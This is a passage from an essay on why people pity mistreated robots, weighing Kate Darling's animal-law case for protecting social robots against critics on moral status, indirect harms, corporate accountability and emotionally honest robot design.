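The most recent evidence comes from people who watched someone else abuse a robot. Viewers at home have no organiser to please and no repair bill to face, so if they still object, those pressures can't be the whole explanation. For *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues showed 201 people recruited online one of three roughly 35-second videos. One was the video of the spider-like robot losing its legs, and the other two showed people kicking and shoving a two-legged robot or a humanoid. The January 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues reports the same number of participants, average age and ratings of how human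 the robots seemed. The two papers therefore almost certainly describe one experiment and shouldn't be counted as independent findings.

Viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot (an average of 4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than about the spider (3.04). They also felt guiltier about the two-legged robot than about the spider, but their guilt about the humanoid and the spider did not differ significantly. Software that read facial expressions through the viewers' webcams detected the most anger at the two-legged robot, which viewers had also found the eeriest.

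Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how human the robots looked. They may be right, but the videos also showed different kinds of abuse. The people kicking the two more humanlike robots were laughing at them, while the person dismantling the spider may have been running a test, as several viewers thought. Some of the viewers' anger may have been at the bullies. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, used 16 video clips and found no significant difference in how immoral the same abuse seemed to viewers when it was done to a human or to a robot.

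The 2026 paper also divided viewers by moral outlook, classing them as more "progressive" the more they valued care and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity. Moral outlook didn't significantly change how the type of robot affected viewers' anger, but their written answers about legal protection differed. Viewers of the spider mostly rejected protection, and one pointed out that robots already have it through "property law". Among the 68 less progressive viewers of the two more humanlike robots, roughly 40% supported some form of protection and 60% opposed it. The 63 more progressive viewers of those robots tended to make protection conditional, for example on robots becoming sentient.

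The 40% figure therefore describes only one group of 68 people, not the whole sample or the public. The written answers can also be read in different ways. The 2025 paper found a "strong counter-argument" for regulation among the spider's viewers, whereas the 2026 paper emphasises how widely those viewers opposed it. The 2025 paper also calls the humanoid "four-legged" when it discusses what viewers wrote, so its account of how they reacted to that robot needs particular caution.

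## Robot rights and moral status: what the workshop was used to argue

Darling presented her legal argument in a paper at We Robot, a 2012 conference at the University of Miami, and the final version came out in the 2016 book *Robot Law*. In March 2013, Robohub introduced the workshop as a way "to test our attachment to robot companions" and printed a passage from the paper with the introduction. Darling's readers and critics have often discussed the workshop and the paper together since.

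### Darling's argument from animal law

The argument has three premises and a cautious conclusion.

1. People respond to social robots as if the robots were alive, even when they know how the machines work.
2. Laws against animal cruelty follow people's attachment to certain animals as well as the animals' capacity to suffer.
3. Cruelty to lifelike things may damage the character of the person who commits it, or harm people who see it, especially children.
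4. Lawmakers should therefore consider limited protection for social robots, along the lines of animal abuse law.

This argument doesn't require robots to be able to suffer, just as a law against defacing war memorials doesn't assume that stone has feelings. Darling thought it premature to debate the rights of machines with humanlike minds. *Silicon Rights* (2012), a law blog post, includes extracts from her paper in which she calls what she has in mind "second-order rights".

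The workshop supports only the first premise. It offers no evidence about animal law or about what cruelty does to people. One of Darling's reasons for legal protection was that the law in a democracy should reflect what most people want, "assuming there is societal demand", but there was hardly any such demand in Geneva.

Darling supports the premise about animal law with American bans on slaughtering horses for meat, which no biological difference between horses and cows can justify. Early campaigns to save the whales interested very few people until the public heard recordings of whale song. She also asks why people dislike seeing someone hold a kitten by the tail. They may object to the kitten's pain, or to watching a reaction they associate with suffering.

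These examples show that attachment affects which animals the law protects, but not that attachment is enough by itself, because horses, cows, whales and kittens can all suffer. A law protecting Pleos would have to rest on attachment alone, or on some other harm to people. Darling recognizes this weakness, acknowledging that debates about animals don't usually treat anthropomorphism as a justification and that many people will want to draw the line at things that don't suffer. This is why she needs the premise about cruelty and its effects on people.

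Legal protection for robots also raises practical problems. Darling suggests defining a social robot as an embodied object with some autonomous behaviour, designed specifically to interact socially with humans. She points out that this would exclude the mine-clearing robot that the colonel pitied. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as mistreating a robot, and the law would restrict what people may do with their own property. The Geneva organisers had bought the Pleos and told everyone that damage was fine, but their permission might have made no difference under a law like those that stop farmers from mistreating their own chickens.

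### Toasters and teddy bears

Derbyshire objected that nobody can torture a machine that isn't sentient, and that one can vandalise or smash a robot but not murder it, because it has no future to lose. This is correct, but it doesn't refute Darling, who never claimed that a Pleo feels anything. They disagree about how people should regard robots. Derbyshire thinks the way to good relations between human beings is to stop presenting machines as human, whereas Darling sees people's sympathy for robots as a kind instinct worth keeping.

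Andy Sellars's question about stuffed animals is harder for Darling to answer. He told her at Harvard that he couldn't make the leap from the Pleo to his dog, and plenty of children love a teddy bear more than they will ever love a robot. Darling answered with Sherry Turkle's research, which Darling's 2012 article explains more fully. A child who comforts a doll is projecting feelings onto it and can stop at will, but people's responses to a robot that demands attention are less voluntary.

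A whimpering Pleo is harder to ignore than a teddy bear, but that doesn't explain why the law should protect only the Pleo. A girl whose brother burns her bear will be miserable even if she chose to become attached to it. In *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, Sweeney (2022) observes that nobody would pass a law against decapitating teddies, although many people would find it distasteful. Darling could argue that the cases differ because hitting a whimpering robot gives people practice at ignoring whimpers, but she would then need evidence that this practice carries over to living things.

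According to Zuckerman, in another exchange at Harvard, Jessa Lingel of Microsoft Research asked Darling whether robots should also have labour protections. Darling replied that rights should follow needs, and that there was no evidence that robots mind working long hours. This reply raises a similar problem for her position, because there is also no evidence that robots mind being attacked with hatchets.

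### Whether cruelty to robots makes people cruel

Kant believed that people have no duties to animals, because animals aren't rational. But he thought that a man who shoots his dog when it can no longer work damages his own humanity, and that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery reconstructs the reasoning. Regularly treating animals badly makes people more likely to treat humans badly. People ought to avoid anything that has this effect, so they ought to avoid treating animals badly. Darling and others make the same argument about lifelike robots.

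The first step is a prediction about behaviour that may be false. It concerns regular mistreatment, so attacking a robot on one afternoon wouldn't count. On Flattery's reading, Kant expected cruelty to spread from animals to humans because both are sentient. But a robot only looks and sounds sentient, so the appearance would have to have the same effect even on someone who knows the robot isn't sentient.

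At the Harvard talk, Tim Davies of the Berkman Center objected that Darling's argument concerned people's character, whereas the law usually prohibits things because of their consequences. To get around this, he suggested talking about simulation instead of anthropomorphism. The law sometimes prohibits simulated harm, such as simulated images of child abuse, so a real victim isn't always necessary. Harming a toy dinosaur is a very different case, however.

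It is also hard to judge character by how people treat robots. The woman who told Darling she could happily torture a robot asked if that made her a bad person, and Darling said yes. But Darling excused the man who had blown up Furbies, saying that Furbies are annoying. She was joking with him, but it isn't obvious what serious principle would condemn the woman but not the man.

Robohub reported that Darling was asking whether mistreating a social robot could be an early sign of an abusive personality. In many American states, reports of animal abuse can trigger a child abuse investigation, because the two often occur in the same homes. If robot abuse turned out to be a similar warning sign, social workers might want to know about it, but banning it wouldn't make anyone less violent, because it wouldn't be the cause of the violence.

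Sweeney's article is the most thorough criticism of this part of the argument. She cites the workshop, which she calls an "experiment" in an "academic setting", and accepts that the participants were uncomfortable. She then examines four ways violence towards robots might harm society: it could desensitise the people who commit it, set a bad example, distress onlookers, or give people practice at hurting others.

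Sweeney responds to the desensitisation argument by suggesting that some other trait may explain why the same people hurt animals and humans. Robots also differ from animals in that people believe an animal's cries come from pain but don't believe this about a robot's. She responds to the worry about setting a bad example by arguing that a child who sees a parent hit a crashed laptop doesn't conclude that hitting people is acceptable. The laptop is a poor comparison because it doesn't cry, but she also cites a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues suggesting that children don't carry conversational habits from artificial agents over to people.

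Sweeney compares onlookers' distress at seeing robots harmed to the distress some people feel at boxing. Broadcasters show boxing to millions of people, including children, and nobody proposes banning it on those grounds. She admits that the worry about people practising violence is more plausible for robots than for video games, because kicking a robot is physically much like kicking a person. But a robot has no warm skin, sweat or blood, she argues, and someone who kicks it believing it feels nothing hasn't learned to overcome the reluctance to cause real pain.

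She also offers her own account of what people are doing when they pity a robot, which she calls fictional dualism. It treats a social robot as a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it. People cry over a character in a film and are laughing about it minutes after they leave the cinema. This fits the workshop quite well, since the participants named and dressed their characters, heard a story about an escape attempt, and relaxed into a lively discussion soon after one of the characters "died". Unlike a film audience, however, they were asked to do the killing themselves.

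Sweeney warns against mistaking correlation for causation, but then cites studies in which adolescents who play video games have better mental health and closer families as evidence that the games may be good for them. Healthier teenagers may just have more time for games. Her main conclusion doesn't depend on these studies. People who want to restrict others' freedom should show that the restriction prevents harm, and nobody has shown this for violence against robots. She writes that teaching one's child to destroy teddies "in a series of sacrificial ceremonies" isn't illegal, but isn't good parenting either. Darling's example of a toddler who kicks a robot pet is likewise a matter for parents rather than the law.

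In her 2021 book, Darling concedes much of this. She writes that research on whether children who abuse animals become more violent is mixed, and that experts disagree. She once began telling Charlie Brooker, the creator of the television series *Black Mirror*, that nobody knew whether violence towards lifelike robots was a healthy outlet, and he supplied the alternative: "whether it just trains people's cruelty muscles." She wants the rules to be based on evidence, but she suspects that research may never settle the question and that laws will follow people's feelings regardless, as they have with animals. She may be right about what legislators will do, but her prediction doesn't give them a reason to pass such laws.

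### From sympathy to moral status

On the most common view of moral status, which Flattery calls the properties view, whether a Pleo matters for its own sake depends on its own properties, not on people's sympathy for it. The most important property is sentience, the ability to feel pleasure or pain. Sympathy can be a useful clue to sentience, since a dog that yelps when someone steps on its paw is probably in pain. But a Pleo's whimper is a stored routine that would sound the same whether or not the Pleo felt anything, so it isn't evidence of pain.

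The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject the view that a being's moral standing depends on its properties. As Flattery summarises their argument, philosophers can't agree on which properties matter or what words like "consciousness" mean, and nobody can be certain which beings have those properties. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that moral standing arises from how beings relate and respond to one another. On this view, the participants' behaviour in Geneva could have helped give the robots some standing. A Pleo that a group had named, fed and dressed might have a moral claim on that group that an identical one in its box did not.

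The view that moral standing arises in relationships describes how people treat animals. Many would never eat a pet but will eat a pig that is no less intelligent. As a guide to how people should treat animals, the view has a serious weakness, because relationships depend partly on looks. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) note in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* that people by default extend more concern to animals with large eyes, furry skin and symmetrical features. On the relational view, a toy company could therefore raise its product's moral standing by giving it larger eyes.

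Denying moral status to a machine that can suffer would be a worse mistake than granting it to one that can't. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine an AI system with the full range of human joy and suffering, housed in a bland box that communicates only by text. It longs to live, but all it can do is warn the user that deleting the program will cancel ongoing tasks, and ask whether to continue. Hardly anyone would form a relationship with the box. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could reply that people ought to be more open to unfamiliar beings, but they would then have to explain why the box deserves openness and a toaster doesn't. The obvious reason is that the box can suffer, which is one of the properties they didn't want moral status to depend on.

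Their point about uncertainty is stronger, and it matters for octopuses and perhaps for some future machines. It gives little support to the Pleo's moral status, because engineers know why the robot whimpers. The relational approach still has followers. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, proposes a relational framework for moral standing in people's interactions with AI.

Darling asked her Harvard audience whether abusing a robot that someone cares about could be a way of abusing that person. This more modest idea is easy to accept. If a nursing-home resident loves a Paro, hitting the robot seal in front of them is cruel. The duty not to do so is indirect, owed to the resident, and would apply equally to a teddy bear.

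### Robot rights and human welfare

Birhane and van Dijk (2020) argue in *Robot Rights?* that robots aren't the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights, and that debating the matter draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm, such as those affected by biased software and surveillance, and the badly paid workers who label training data. They also describe Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who said in October 2019 that a delivery robot had trapped her on the road by blocking her way onto the pavement. They write that asking whether a ban would infringe the robots' rights is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim".

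In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale also worry that robot rights could legally shield the companies behind the machines from accountability. They think the best analogy for robot rights is corporate rights, which in their view have mostly weakened workers, consumers and voters. They therefore want the debate to centre on limits for machines.

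Much of this is aimed at people who expect machines to become sentient, which Darling's argument doesn't require. Birhane and van Dijk are closer to her on the treatment of robots than their title suggests. They compare an abused robot to the actor in Milgram's experiments, who suffered no injustice even though some participants went home afraid that they had killed him. They write that the only possible victims of robot abuse are the abuser and perhaps society at large, which "may have reasons to reject such practices". Except for the word "rights", this is nearly Darling's argument from indirect duty.

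The worry about companies is a bigger problem for Darling. A law protecting social robots could restrict what the public may do to a company's machines. For example, a wheelchair user might have to justify shoving aside a delivery robot that had a friendly face. Darling herself warned in 2012 that legal protection could increase the market value of social robots and speed up their sale.

In her 2021 book, Kate Darling answers the charge that robot rights are a distraction by arguing that empathy isn't zero-sum, just as parents don't love their first child less when they have a second. She cites a 2019 study of Americans by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino, which found that people who wanted the government to help with health care were over 80 percent more likely to support animal rights than people who opposed such help, with political ideology held constant. She also admits that compassion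 fatigue is real.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that kindness to a Pleo leaves less kindness for people. But the critics' main complaint is about attention. A legislature that spends a week on robot abuse has one week less for biased software, however kind its members are. Darling has since made a similar point. Duke Sanford, Duke University's public policy school, reports that in a spring 2026 lecture there she described people who rush to help a stranded delivery robot but overlook the deeper problem that cities are built for able-bodied people.

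### Transparency and emotional alignment

If the problem is that robots fool people's emotions, designers could stop making robots that do this. Fisher mentioned this remedy in his 2013 article on the workshop. A group of European roboticists had proposed five ethical rules, including one that robots should not be deceptive and that "their machine nature must be transparent".

Telling people that a robot is a machine may do little to change how they treat it. Everyone at the Geneva workshop already knew that the Pleos were machines. Students at the MIT Media Lab knew the same about Kismet, a robot with an expressive face, but according to Darling's 2012 article, they often put up a curtain between themselves and Kismet because the robot distracted them. Some owners of Sony's AIBO took the robot dog out of the room before they undressed.

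How people talk about a robot may matter more. In *'Who's Johnny?'*, Darling (2015) argues from her Hexbug experiment that names and stories can affect how people treat a robot. She argues that designers and policymakers could use them to encourage anthropomorphism where it is useful and discourage it elsewhere. However, the experiment's main results were fragile, and calling a Pleo an object would not stop it from whimpering.

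Schwitzgebel and Sebo argue that artificial entities should be designed so that users' emotional reactions fit the entities' capacities and moral status. A simple tool with a cute interface that elicits deep empathy, such as a Pleo, violates this policy because people respond as if it had more moral status than it does. They argue that a label reading "I am not sentient" wouldn't solve the problem, since users might believe the label and still feel that the machine was sentient.

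Schwitzgebel and Sebo also use what they call "the Darling-Kant point", Darling's reasoning that people who regularly suppress their sympathy for lifelike machines might become more callous towards humans and animals. They say that this needs testing, but treat it as a further reason to avoid designs that provoke such sympathy. Flattery similarly concludes that anyone who accepts the indirect argument for robot rights has some reason to minimise production of the robots it would protect.

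Designing robots not to evoke unwarranted emotion seems a better response than legal protection, because it deals with the same possible harm without making it a crime to break one's own toy. But a Paro robot seal that evoked no emotion would be useless in a nursing home. Schwitzgebel and Sebo make an exception for fiction and role-play, provided that people's ordinary attitudes return afterwards, and the workshop would probably qualify. They suggest that governments might let companies sell emotionally misleading products to adults with clear labels but ban their sale to children, which could affect toys like Pleo.

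Their policy covers chatbots as well as robots. They are particularly concerned about AI companions, on which some users spend large sums while neglecting human relationships. Where experts can't agree on whether a system has moral status, they want its design to convey that uncertainty. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the policy assumes someone can assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. That assessment is easy for a Pleo. The paper recommends avoiding interfaces that encourage users to infer sentience from humanlike behaviour or from what a system reports about itself.

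Darling now leads a research team on robotics, ethics and society at the Robotics and AI Institute, and she still takes a robot dinosaur to meetings. At Duke, a student named Reasin petted the dinosaur, called Mr. Spaghetti, and was surprised to feel fond of "a bundle of circuits". Reasin had worried that comparing robots to animals would encourage people to replace human relationships with machines. Darling explained that she meant the comparison more broadly. She said people have long worked with horses and dogs because their abilities differ from human ones, and could work with robots in the same way. She still makes the argument about character, and told the students that Alexa's feature for getting children to say "please" builds better habits.

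Her legal arguments have shifted in emphasis toward protecting users. In 2012 she listed the commercial exploitation of people's bonds with robots as a possible drawback of giving robots legal protection. At Duke she described companion apps that had used emotional cues to sell upgrades, and users' distress when features disappeared. "The only way to address it is with regulation," she said, referring to protections for users.
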